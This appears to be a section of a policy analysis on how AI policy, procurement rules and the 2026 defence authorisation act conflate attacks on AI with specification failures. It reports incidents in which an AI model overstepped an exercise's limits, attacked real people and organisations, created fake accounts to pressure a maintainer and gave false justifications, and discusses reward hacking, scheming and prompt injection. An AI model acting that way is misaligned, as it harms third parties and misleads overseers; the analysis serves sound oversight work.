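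By then the centre had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. The new name followed the federal government's change of terminology, which some experts consider more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). Under that name, it helped write the October 2026 definition of a control incident.

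The timing also counts against a political explanation for the earlier documents. The Pentagon's list of causes dates from 2012, and NIST removed misaligned goals from its profile of generative AI in July 2024, when both institutes still had "safety" in their names. The renamings may have made security language more attractive to later writers, but they cannot have caused those two decisions.

### Advocates writing for defence readers

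People who want officials to take misalignment seriously may also contribute to the conflation. Apollo Research tests AI models for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Its December 2025 brief on the annual defence bill, *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act*, covers sections 1512 and 1513, which require the Pentagon to protect its AI against dangers such as prompt injection, data poisoning and tampering. Apollo argued that these measures could also help against malicious insiders and outsiders, who "could induce misalignment" by poisoning a model's training data or deliberately designing it with the wrong goals.

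The argument for merging the two is technically sound, since poisoned data can teach an agent the wrong objective. It is also useful in practice, because an official with a legal duty to prevent data poisoning has a reason to ask what goals a model has learned, while a general warning that AI might have the wrong goals would create no comparable duty. A good test for misaligned behaviour could then expose a bad objective whatever its origin.

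Every case in this part of the brief is an attack under the no-opponent test, so a reader who stopped there might protect the training data, vet the engineers and consider the problem solved. The automatic gun that shoots down friendly supply drones would pass those checks, because loyal engineers trained it on clean data with a score that ignored friendly losses.

Apollo does not make this mistake in the brief as a whole. It suggests that research institutes authorised by section 224 should study threats from misaligned behaviour, whether or not an attacker is involved. For section 1533, which creates a team to assess the Pentagon's models, it recommends testing for scheming and comparing the results with failure rates officials agreed in advance. But a cybersecurity office may read only the provisions that concern it.

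Apollo published the brief after the House of Representatives had passed the bill, so it did not shape the text the House approved. The brief might influence how the Pentagon carries out the law, but there is no public evidence yet that it has.

### Failures that look like intrusions

An attack and a specification failure can leave the same entry in a log, as the server example showed. The UK AI Security Institute ran into this problem in July 2026 while testing Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model. The exercise asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with access to the real internet left on. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

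In the most serious run described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026), the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer would have had little reason to suspect anyone but a human attacker. The institute's first report, on 4 August, was labelled "Security Incident". Its analysis of the model's alignment followed on 23 October.

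That analysis required more than reading the logs. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the exercise in simulation and questioned the model about what it was allowed to do. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The researchers warn that such false justifications could complicate analysing misaligned behaviour. An investigator who trusted the model's written reasoning might conclude that it had simply misunderstood the exercise.

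Sometimes the developer does not notice the behaviour. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 141,000 transcripts that found three cases in which Claude models had entered real systems without authorisation. The search missed a fourth, which turned up in a further set of transcripts. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. The owner of an affected system does not have those transcripts and sees only the intrusion.

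Policy writers who react quickly see an incident's effects before they know its cause. Mehta (2026), in *Out of Bounds*, called a separate incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face a "cyber incident" and blamed both the laboratories' cybersecurity and AI regulation. That label accurately describes the effect on the victim, but it does not identify what was wrong with the agent.

This explanation fits reports of particular incidents better than it fits general definitions. The Pentagon wrote its list of causes long before AI agents could break into other companies' systems. The incidents of 2026 may even have made policy clearer, since they prompted the October definition.

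### Divided research funding

Research funders once clearly separated the two subjects. The US National Science Foundation's programme on Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, to which a researcher studying reward hacking might have applied, excluded research on "securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries". DARPA paid for defences against attacks through Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, where a researcher studying altered stop signs would have applied. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* cites both programmes as evidence that safety and security had developed separately.

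A division like this more plausibly leads policy writers to omit one of the problems than to merge the two, because it made the distinction official. A government office that takes its advice from one research community will hear mostly about that community's problems, and may not know what it is missing. Nuclear policy is a precedent. Governments negotiated safety and security separately there too, and the International Atomic Energy Agency has recently suggested that the two communities would benefit from more cooperation.

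Newer programmes mix the subjects more. The UK's Alignment Project aims to reduce "safety and security risks from misaligned AI systems", and the DARPA programme proposed in the 2025 AI Action Plan combines interpretability and control with adversarial robustness. The institutes authorised by section 224 of the defence bill would build test beds for military AI that could be used to study either cause. These programmes could bring the two communities together, but funders could also spend most of the money on the subject they already understand. The split in past funding is documented, but there is no direct evidence that it affected how officials wrote policy.

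### Brevity, copying and deliberate breadth

Policy writers may sometimes merge the two simply because they lack space. A national strategy that assigns dozens of tasks cannot define every kind of failure. Lack of space is a weaker explanation when the document is long or the definition already lists many causes. The Pentagon's directive leaves out the example of a badly chosen objective, which would take only a few words to add.

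Copying better explains the directive, whose list of causes barely changed between 2012 and 2023. Reopening an agreed definition takes time and may restart old arguments, so leaving it alone was understandable.

Officials may also want a broad term. Chris Sestito, who runs the AI security company HiddenLayer, told Axios that overly rigid definitions of safety and security could backfire. This is a good reason for the directive to use a general word such as "failure", but it does not explain why the directive's examples leave out bad objectives.

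Brevity and copying can explain merging, but an agency's mandate better explains absorption. Omission may just reflect a sensible limit on a document's subject, as in NIST's vocabulary of attacks, but that doesn't explain the omission in NIST's general profile of generative AI. The wording about goals disappeared between the profile's draft and final versions, which don't show why. NIST's internal comments from the months between them would be better evidence of the drafters' reasons than inferences from the published text.

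## Effects on risk assessment

The claim that merging attack and specification failure is costly rests on four premises:

1. Policy documents merge the two causes.
2. People who assess risks under those documents take over the merged category.
3. The merged category changes their estimates, or the order in which they rank risks.
4. They then make a different choice, and that choice does harm.

The argument needs all four premises, because a confused definition does no harm if no assessor uses it. The first premise is true of some documents, such as Directive 3000.09, and false of others, such as the October 2026 guidance on control incidents. Absorption and omission could cause harm in the same way, but through a category that is too narrow instead of too broad. The remaining premises concern what assessors do, which is hard to check because agencies and companies seldom publish their risk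 assessments.

### Whether assessors inherit the category

An executive order of October 2023 gave the US agencies responsible for critical infrastructure 90 days to assess the risks of AI in their sectors. In *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, compared all 17 assessments, from nine agencies, with six activities drawn from federal guidance.

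| Activity | Result for the 17 assessments |
|---|---|
| Document the method | 15 fully, 2 partly |
| Identify uses of AI | 17 fully |
| Identify the risks, including their likelihood | 16 partly, 1 not at all |
| Evaluate the level of risk | None fully |
| Identify ways to reduce the risks | 16 fully, 1 not at all |
| Match those measures to the risks | 7 partly, 10 not at all |

Only one assessment included an estimate of how likely any risk was, and none measured likelihood and severity together. The third premise fails for the whole set because there was no combined estimate for a merged category to distort. The agencies attributed these gaps to the deadline and the pace of change in AI, but they had also followed a Department of Homeland Security template that omitted likelihood. The assessments don't support the second premise either, because the department's guidance already listed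 attacks on AI separately from design failures.

GAO's definitions fit attacks better than design failures. It defines likelihood as the probability that a threat "is capable of exploiting a given vulnerability", and impact as the harm from unauthorised disclosure, modification or destruction of information, or from the loss of information or of a system's availability. A "threat" can be any harmful event, so accidents are not excluded. But the uptime agent's skipped patch involves no exploited vulnerability and none of the listed harms. An assessor who applied the definitions literally would have nothing to enter for this agent, even though it is plainly a design failure. GAO's short public summary refers explicitly to attacks, describing the missing information as "how much harm an attack could cause or the probability of attacks".

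The wording might therefore matter once assessors start to fill in numbers, but that has been slow to happen. A revised template from August 2024 kept design failures separate and allowed percentages or rankings, but still did not fully cover likelihood. The department agreed to fix this and expected to finish by March 2025. In February 2026, GAO still listed its recommendation as open because a wider review of infrastructure policy had put the work on hold. Completion was then estimated for 31 March 2027.

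### Why the two likelihoods behave differently

The third premise has a firmer basis in theory. The risk of attack depends on attackers' motives and means and changes as they adapt, so last year's rate of successful attacks is a weak guide to next year's. A filter that stops nine out of ten planted messages this month may stop fewer next month, because attackers abandon the wording that fails.

The rate of specification failures depends on how often the system runs and how hard it searches for a high score. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' comparison found that models gamed their specifications more often after reinforcement learning for reasoning, so an upgrade can raise the rate even if the written objective stays the same. Between upgrades, the rate should be steadier than the rate of attacks because the agent, unlike an attacker, is not trying to get round the company's defences.

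The contrast between attacks and specification failures is sharpest for an attack on a chosen target. Someone who sends planted messages to every agent on the internet will hit busy systems more often than quiet ones, so successful attacks will also increase with use.

### A numerical comparison

Suppose that a hosting company and a government ministry use the same agent to look after servers. The agent games its objective once in 5,000 runs. The company runs it 10,000 times a year and has few enemies. The ministry runs it only 100 times a year, but on a server that foreign spies would like to enter. To keep the sums simple, each faces at most one attack a year. (All the figures are invented.)

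| | Hosting company | Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Expected specification failures | 10,000 ÷ 5,000 = 2 | 100 ÷ 5,000 = 0.02 |
| Chance of an attempted attack × chance that it succeeds | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 |
| Expected failures of both kinds | 2.06 | 0.47 |
| After halving the success of attacks | 2.03 | 0.245 |
| After halving the rate of specification failure | 1.06 | 0.46 |

A message filter that halves the success of attacks removes almost half of the ministry's expected failures and about 1.5% of the company's. Work on the objective mainly reduces the company's failures. An assessor who knows only the totals, 2.06 and 0.47, cannot tell which measure to choose.

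Pooled figures are also misleading when someone applies them elsewhere. If the company reports 2.06 failures per 10,000 runs and the ministry uses this rate to plan, the ministry will expect about 0.02 failures a year, when the true figure is 0.47, some 23 times higher. A company that used the ministry's rate would expect 47 failures instead of two.

The ranking also depends on how much damage each failure does, which the table leaves out. If a successful attack costs the hosting company 100 times as much as a skipped patch, the 0.06 attacks cost as much as six specification failures, and the filter becomes the better purchase. The break-even ratio is about 33. Attackers try to do damage, so an assessor who gives every failure the same severity will usually underrate attacks.

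The example supports the third premise only if the assessor merges the causes in the calculation. A single "AI failure" heading does no harm if the report still lists the four inputs under it.

### Failures that share a cause

Two expected failures a year can mean quite different things, depending on whether the failures are independent. Suppose that the hosting company's 10,000 runs consist of 100 updates on each of 100 servers. If each run fails independently, the chance of at least one failure in a year is

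1 − (1 − 1/5,000)^10,000 ≈ 86%

and the company will practically never see 100 failures at once. But all the agents have the same objective and receive the same updates. If one update in 5,000 has the feature that makes skipping it attractive, then every copy skips that update. The company now has about a 2% chance of trouble in any year, and when trouble comes it affects all 100 servers. The expected number is still two. A company that had planned to repair a couple of servers a year would be badly unprepared.

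A safeguard is also weaker when its failures share a cause with those of the system it checks. Consider an agent that mistakenly skips a patch once in 5,000 runs. If a second agent reviewed its decisions and made mistakes independently at the same rate, both would fail together once in 25 million runs. But a reviewer with the same objective approves every skipped patch, so the rate remains one in 5,000.

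*Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022), a RAND study, describes a real case in which sensors failed together without an attacker. In March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, as she walked a bicycle across the road. Two of the car's three sensor systems failed to identify her correctly. The software changed its classification of her at least six times in the last 5.6 seconds, and each time it discarded the record of her earlier positions. A majority vote among the sensors would not have helped. If three sensors each miss 10% of pedestrians independently, at least two of them miss the same person 2.8% of the time, but if they always fail together, the figure is 10%.

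Attacks have shared causes too, since a planted message that deceives one agent will probably deceive its copies. The two kinds of failure are also not independent. An attacker who slows down an update to exploit a penalty that is too small needs the faulty objective to succeed, so a better objective would lower the risk in both rows of the table. Keeping the causes separate makes this link easier to see, provided the assessor doesn't treat them as unrelated.

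### Estimating the risk of attack

An assessor has to estimate what an opponent will try and whether it will work before putting the values 0.9 and 0.5 in a table. The main part of the RAND study examined how much laboratory results help with these estimates. In its scenario, the US military uses AI to search camera images, radar images and intercepted signals for a valuable asset that the enemy is trying to keep hidden.

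In laboratory tests, an attacker with complete knowledge of a simple image classifier cut its accuracy from 73% to 8%, and one who knew neither the model's design nor its training data cut it to 18%. Zhang and colleagues then designed coloured patches to fool systems that detect vehicles from the air. On a computer, the patches reduced detection almost to zero. The team then printed them, attached them to a Jeep and filmed it from a drone. The patches stopped working above roughly 100 feet because the camera could no longer resolve the pattern. At the distances of real surveillance, an enemy would need patches at least the size of football fields. Even a patch that worked 99% of the time would leave the vehicle visible about once every 3.3 seconds of video.

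Simulated metal reflectors on vehicles reduced a radar model's detection score from 57% to 32%, but retraining brought it back to 56%. An elaborate attack on a speaker-identification system lowered its accuracy from 82% to 70%, while simply reducing the recording's sampling rate lowered it to 32%. The team concluded that attacks meant to hide objects endanger the military less than academic research had implied. It recommended that assessors establish whether an opponent wants to interfere with a system, what the opponent could plausibly do, and how much the attack and countermeasures would cost.

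The RAND study did not cover decoys or attacks delivered through the military's own networks, and it tested few models. It also warned that attacks on speech systems were nearing practical use. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), written for the US Air Force, expressed more concern, calling attacks on AI components "of high consequence", though it agreed that ordinary cyber defence comes first. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) largely agreed with RAND, noting that academic attacks may fail in real conditions and that an intruder who already has access will often find an ordinary cyber attack more practical.

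AI agents have since weakened the reassuring part of this conclusion. RAND left out digital delivery partly because an enemy would first have to break into a network. An attacker can now reach an agent that reads email or helpdesk messages without breaking in. In 2026, the companies' models also hacked real organisations without an attacker directing them, which suggests that ordinary intrusions now require less human skill. Both developments suggest that the risk is higher than in 2022, but neither is enough to estimate the probability for a particular server. RAND's questions about motive, means and cost are still useful, even where its answers are out of date.

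An assessor does not need to answer those questions for a specification failure. The natural way to estimate its rate is to count failures in many ordinary runs. Benchmarks such as *CheatBench* are a poor substitute because their tasks invite cheating. Copying either a laboratory attack rate or a benchmark's cheating rate into a risk table would probably overstate the risk, but correcting each figure would require different evidence.

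### Estimating from past incidents

Some records of past incidents include whether harm was intentional. The AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of reported harms, has used several coding schemes. In an early one, *CSETv0*, two annotators from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) independently classified each incident. Of 100 incidents, 72 were labeled accidents, 24 unclear and 4 "deliberate or expected". The annotators could record more than one cause per incident, and they chose "specification" for 45 incidents and "robustness" for 35.

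The definitions behind these numbers don't support the apparent conclusion that attacks are rare and specification failures common. The scheme classed an incident as deliberate if the system behaved more or less as someone responsible for it expected. An attacker is not responsible for the system, and the attack surprises those who are. The planted helpdesk message would therefore count as an accident, and so would the uptime agent's skipped patch. "Robustness" covered unsafe behaviour caused by the surroundings or the inputs, so it grouped fog with doctored images. "Specification" covered any behaviour that departed from the true intentions of designers or operators, whether or not the objective was at fault. The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* does not include this scheme among those the database now applies.

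The AI Incident Database's newer MIT classification labels 560 incidents unintentional, 416 intentional and 12 other. "Intentional" means the harm was an expected result of pursuing some goal. A swindler who imitates an executive's voice meets that definition, although nobody has attacked the AI system, which did what its user wanted. Such cases are numerous, and MIT reports that more of the recorded incidents involve systems for making deepfake videos than systems with any other purpose. MIT also reports that the intentional share rose every year from 2021 to 2025. A security manager who took this for a rise in attacks on AI systems could spend money on protecting models from tampering when the growing problem was fraud.

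For *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) coded 499 incidents by hand. They found malicious use in 198 but weakness against adversarial prompts in only 19. Their list of 14 types of failure doesn't include a badly chosen objective, so their data can't be used to compare adversarial attacks with specification failures.

The MIT classification matches the distinction better because it has separate categories for attacks and for misaligned goals, which include reward hacking. The database's totals limit how many incidents can fall into each category. The privacy and security domain has 76 incidents, so at most 76 are classified as attacks. The domain that contains reward hacking has 261 incidents, of which 253 are under "lack of capability or robustness", so at most eight are under misaligned goals.

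The count of eight almost certainly far understates how often specification failures happen. The database relies on the press and volunteers for reports, and the press rarely covers failures such as a server left unpatched. Li and colleagues warn that sensational harms such as deepfakes may be overreported, while companies have little reason to publish problems they find in their own tests. Counts of attacks have a different defect, since most attacks in the database were experiments that did no real-world harm, according to *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025). *Position* (Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues, 2024) surveyed nine databases and found only one that concentrated on AI security, with 32 incidents.

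Hoffmann's scheme separates attacks from unintentional harm, but a bad objective can fit two of its categories. "AI failure" covers errors, malfunctions and bias, while "integration harm" covers systems that work as intended but do damage in their setting. Hoffmann also treats intent as a spectrum that includes negligence and recklessness, and assumes that doubtful cases were unintentional. That rule is reasonable, but it means the unintentional total may include some intentional harm.

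Applying the labels more consistently would not solve all of these problems, because even perfect agreement on "intentional" would leave fraud and attacks in the same group. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) tested whether language models could apply the labels as consistently as people by having two reviewers and eight models classify 10 incidents. On the labels for cause, which cover who was responsible, intent and timing, every model agreed with the reviewers' joint verdict more often than the reviewers had at first agreed with each other. However, the sample was tiny, and timing is an easy label because about 98% of all recorded incidents occur after deployment.

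Incident databases also record only the runs that went wrong. To calculate a failure rate, such as one in 5,000, an assessor also needs the total number of runs. A company's own logs could provide both the number of failures and the total, if someone investigated the cause of each failure.

### From a wrong estimate to a harmful choice

A wrong estimate does harm only if it changes a decision. Suppose the hosting company can afford either the message filter or work on the objective, each of which costs $50,000 a year. The filter prevents 0.03 failures a year, at about $1.7 million per failure, while work on the objective prevents one a year, at $50,000. If the failures are equally severe, a company that bought the filter because its assessment listed only a total of 2.06 AI failures would have wasted most of its money.

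In other circumstances the same mistake would make no difference. The company might be able to afford both measures, or a regulator might require the filter anyway. The company might already require a person to approve every skipped patch, which would catch many failures of either kind. It might also keep agents away from important servers, as the Five Eyes agencies advise.

The available evidence does not show which of these situations is typical. Ten of the 17 assessments that GAO read did not match any measure to any risk, so readers could not trace the choices in them to a category. RAND studied only attacks, and the incident databases do not record what risk assessment, if any, preceded an incident. None of these sources links a policy's wording to a worse assessment or to harm.

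An experiment could test the second and third premises fairly cheaply. Researchers would give teams of professional assessors the same descriptions of the hosting company and the ministry, with enough detail to work out the probabilities. Half the teams would get a template with a single heading for AI failure, and the other half would get one with separate headings for attacks and specification failures. The researchers could then compare the teams' estimates and chosen measures with the known answers. If both groups chose the filter for the ministry and the work on the objective for the company, the wording would matter less than critics suppose. The fourth premise would take longer to test, because researchers would have to follow real organisations long enough to see whether their choices prevented failures.

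## Effects on procurement requirements

A vague term can do more damage in a contract than in a strategy, because a supplier only has to deliver what the contract requires. Suppose an army orders an automatic gun to guard its depot against drones, and the contract requires the gun's AI to be "secure" and "robust". Engineers could read those words in at least three ways.

| Reading | What the buyer asks for | What can still go wrong |
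|---|---|---|
| The gun withstands attackers | Trials with false signals; protected training data; proof that nobody has altered the software | It shoots down the army's own supply drones, because its score ignores them |
| The gun copes with ordinary variation | Trials in fog, dust and heat | It shoots down supply drones in any weather |
| The gun does what the army intends | Sight of the scoring rule; trials with friendly drones; a right to have the gun retrained | An enemy's false signals make a supply drone look hostile |

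A supplier can satisfy every security requirement and still deliver a gun trained on a score that counts only hostile drones destroyed. If that gun destroys a friendly supply drone, the army will struggle to show a breach of contract, because nobody tampered with the gun and it passed the trials named in the contract. The supplier also has a reason to interpret the requirements as being about security, since that kind of compliance is easier to prove. An auditor can check software against an existing list of security controls, but to check a scoring rule, someone must first find out what the officers want.

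### Two acceptance tests for one system

An acceptance test is a trial that a product must pass before the buyer takes delivery. The army could write one test to check whether a system withstands manipulated inputs and another to check whether its objective was wrongly specified.

In the deception test, the army flies 150 drones of the enemy's type and 150 of its own past the gun, which records its decisions without firing. The army then repeats each flight while testers try to change the gun's decision, using any false radio signal, paint or flight path on an agreed list. The gun passes if it makes the same decision both times in at least 285 of the 300 pairs.

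The objective test uses only the flights without deception. Officers who have not seen the scoring rule decide beforehand what each outcome is worth to them: 1 point for destroying a hostile drone and minus 9 for destroying a friendly one. The gun passes if it would have destroyed no friendly drones and scores at least 130 on the officers' scale.

Here is how two guns might do. (The figures are invented.)

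| | Gun trained on the crude score | Gun trained on the officers' scale |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that deception changed, of 300 | 0 | 30 |
| Deception test | Pass | Fail |
| Hostile drones destroyed, of 150 | 150 | 140 |
| Friendly drones destroyed, of 150 | 150 | 0 |
| Points on the officers' scale | 150 − 9 × 150 = −1,200 | 140 |
| Objective test | Fail | Pass |

The crude gun passes the deception test because it fires at everything, so false signals cannot change whether it fires. The better gun fires only above its 90% threshold, and false signals can push it over that threshold. Its makers could pass the test by lowering the threshold until the gun fired at nearly anything, but that would make it worse. A buyer who compared the guns by hostile drones destroyed would also choose the wrong one, because the crude gun destroys 150 and the better gun 140.

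A stricter deception test would count correct decisions instead of unchanged ones, and the crude gun would fail it. But testers can't judge whether a decision is correct until someone has settled what the gun should do about supply drones, and settling that is most of the work in the objective test.

Passing the objective test is equally weak evidence of resistance to attack. A gun that shot down 2% of friendly drones would have only about a 5% chance of shooting down none in 150 flights (0.98^150 ≈ 0.048), so the army can be fairly confident that the better gun's rate is below 2%. But this assumes that later flights resemble the test flights, and an enemy will look for flights that differ from them.

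The test of the gun's objective works only if someone thinks to include supply drones in it. A right to read the scoring rule would cost little to add, but it would not show whether the gun had learned to pursue something other than its score.

### The 2026 defence authorisation act

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) is the annual law that sets policy for the US military. The act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, and four of its sections affect what the Pentagon must require of AI.

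*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (U.S. Congress, 2025) orders a department-wide cybersecurity policy for AI. The policy must cover threats that include prompt injection, model tampering, supply chain attacks and data leakage. It must also cover serialization attacks, which hide malicious code in a saved model file so that it runs when someone loads the file, and model extraction, in which an outsider copies a model. Of these threats, only data leakage could easily happen without an attacker. The policy must also set standards for testing and monitoring, but their stated aim is to protect systems from "corruption and unauthorized manipulation", and a specification failure can occur without either.

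*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires a framework of security practices, followed by an amendment to the Pentagon's acquisition regulations, or a similar step, to make the practices binding on contractors who develop, deploy, store or host its AI. The section first refers broadly to risks "from the use of such technologies", but it sets the level of protection more narrowly, in proportion to the risks of the technology "being stolen or tampered with", and gives priority to the systems that most interest attackers.

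The risk of theft or tampering is a poor guide to the risk of specification failure. An agent that closes helpdesk tickets without solving the problems is unlikely to interest a spy, so it would attract light requirements even if it ran thousands of times a day. The definition of the technology to be protected also covers source code and the "methods and algorithms" used in development, which would normally include a reward function. A contractor would therefore have to protect the gun's reward function from theft and sabotage, but nothing in the section would require anyone to check whether the function was right.

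That check could come under *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), which creates a team, led by the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, to write a standard framework for assessing models. The framework must include performance standards, testing procedures, security requirements, documentation of how developers built a model, and compliance with ethical principles. The section does not mention objectives, but an official could include the objective test in the testing procedures and request the scoring rule as documentation. Apollo Research has urged the team to test for scheming.

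The compulsory assessments cover only "major" AI systems. To count as major, a system must have at least 500 users a year and affect an information system that the government already rates as high-impact or that would do serious harm "if compromised". A threshold worded partly in security terms therefore helps decide which systems receive the assessment that might catch a bad objective. The depot gun, with its handful of operators, would probably fall below 500 users. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) point out in *The NDAA* that some of the most powerful systems may also have few users, and that it is unclear how the Pentagon will assess them.

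*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025) sets up a committee of senior officials to plan for AI more advanced than any that exists. The committee's strategy must assess how commanders could keep the ability to override such systems. An override is useful against both adversarial attacks and specification failures if a person notices the problem in time, but the operator of the depot gun may discover the mistake only after seeing the wreckage.

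Congress therefore mostly kept the two problems separate. Sections 1512 and 1513 deal with attackers, and section 1533 deals with how well a model works. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) and WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* both place data poisoning under section 1512, although the statute names it in section 1513. This error mixes up the two security sections but does not confuse security with model performance.

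The security practices will reach suppliers through binding contract rules, whereas the assessment framework directs the Pentagon's own staff. The act does not specify who must fix a bad objective found in an assessment, or who must pay for the fix. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, published by ARI, an advocacy group that lobbied for section 1513, argues that procurement requirements give vendors a market incentive to build in security. By the same reasoning, vendors have less incentive to work on whatever the requirements leave out.

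Political support is also uneven. Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, finds that Congress and the Pentagon agree on securing AI, but that section 1533 is in tension with the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy, which accepts imperfect alignment for the sake of speed. Kraus suggests that the assessments may focus less on safety than the section's text implies.

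### Deadlines and progress by December 2026

| Section | What the act requires | Deadline | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Cybersecurity policy | 16 June 2026 | Deadline passed; no duty to publish |
| 1512 | Report to Congress on gaps in security | 31 August 2026 | Deadline passed; no duty to publish |
| 1513 | Progress update to Congress | 16 June 2026 | Deadline passed; no duty to publish |
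| 1513 | Framework and contract rules | None | Depends partly on a certification scheme under review |
| 1533 | Assessment team | 1 June 2026 | Deadline passed; briefing goes to Congress |
| 1533 | Assessment framework | 1 June 2027 | Not yet due |
| 1533 | Assessment of major systems | 1 January 2028 | Not yet due |
| 1535 | Steering committee | 1 April 2026 | No public sign of it by 30 June |
| 1535 | Committee's report | 31 January 2027 | Not yet due; unclassified part must be public |

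Outsiders can't easily tell whether the Pentagon met a deadline, because most of the documents go only to congressional committees. Basumallik and colleagues found no public evidence as of the end of June that the steering committee existed, but they note that the Pentagon wasn't required to announce it. The committee has no staff or budget of its own.

The contract rules face a more visible obstacle in the certification scheme they may have to build on. Congress wants the section 1513 framework to extend existing schemes where feasible, and names the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, under which defence contractors show that they protect sensitive information. That scheme began with the defence act for 2020 but took effect only in late 2025 (Crowell & Moring, *CMMC For AI?*, 2026). In August 2026 the Pentagon suspended the next phase, due on 10 November, while a task force reviewed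 the programme (SecurityInfoWatch, *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program*, 2026). The task force had outlined reforms by late October (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026). Attaching AI rules to such a slow and unsettled scheme could take years.

For assessment, the shortage may be of staff. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing the military's responsible use of AI had filled three of its 10 posts in February. In November, the Pentagon renamed the office that leads the section 1533 team the "Super Intelligence Office" and said the change did not affect that office's mission (Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026)).

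Meanwhile, the White House's June memorandum gave officials 120 days, until early October, to revise purchasing so that the newest models arrive quickly. That deadline was about eight months before the assessment framework is due. The Pentagon issued guidance on buying AI in October, but it covered "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*). Those requirements concern how a model behaves, not who might attack it, so the department can evidently include such requirements in its purchasing. A Senate bill introduced that month would add reporting duties for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

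### Civilian purchasing in the United States

The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the federal government, has moved faster. Its new contract clause for language models took effect on 19 October 2026. The clause covers chatbots and agents that handle government data, mainly to protect that data, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

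The clause nevertheless covers more than security. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that the government may run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety and "other factors determined by the Government", and may suspend its use at any time. Under that wording, an agency could look for a badly chosen objective, but it is not required to.

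Contractors must also report, within seven days, any material change that weakens a model's guardrails or behavioural constraints, or that worsens its performance or truthfulness. This would cover a supplier that quietly loosened an agent's restrictions, but not the agent that maximises raw uptime, because nothing about that agent has changed. The customer wrote that agent's objective, so a duty on the supplier could not fully solve the problem. Wiley's summary mentions a duty that might help, which requires the contractor to supply guidance and documentation where compliance depends on how the customer sets up the model.

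### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Public buyers in Europe will rely on the European Union's AI Act of 2024, although it regulates products rather than purchases. Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to achieve appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. It treats robustness as resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and cybersecurity as a separate requirement of resilience to unauthorised outsiders who exploit the system's weaknesses. The article lists data poisoning, model poisoning and adversarial examples under cybersecurity.

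A system can have a specification failure even if it meets requirements for accuracy, robustness to errors and resistance to attack. Suppose an employer wants to find people who will do a job well, but the supplier trains its software to predict whom past managers hired. The software may predict those choices accurately, cope with misspelt forms and resist doctored CVs, and still recommend the wrong people.

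Other parts of the act narrow the gap. Article 9 requires suppliers to look for risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and to test a system against measures that suit its intended purpose. The applicant software might well fail these requirements if past managers had discriminated. But the act defines the intended purpose as the use the *provider* intends, as described in its own documents. A supplier who described the software's purpose as predicting hiring decisions would therefore be testing it against the proxy. The act also excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not apply to the army's gun.

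### The designation of Anthropic

In 2026, the US government made unusual use of its purchasing law on hostile interference. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon restricted military use of its Claude models, and the company refused to drop two limits, on lethal autonomous warfare and on surveillance of American citizens (Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*). The government rejected any restrictions, citing national security (Metz, *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk*). On 27 February and 3 March, President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk and told all federal agencies to stop using its products.

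The Pentagon relied on two statutes, which led to separate lawsuits. The statutes define a supply-chain risk in similar terms but differ on who poses it.

| | Title 10, section 3252 | Title 41, section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might interfere | An adversary | Any person |
| How | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, or otherwise subverting the system | Sabotage, maliciously adding an unwanted function, extracting data, or otherwise manipulating the product |
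| To what end | To spy on, deny, disrupt or otherwise degrade the system | To spy on, deny, disrupt or otherwise manipulate the product |
| Court | Federal district court in California | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | Against the government, August 2026 | For the government, 2–1, 25 September 2026 |

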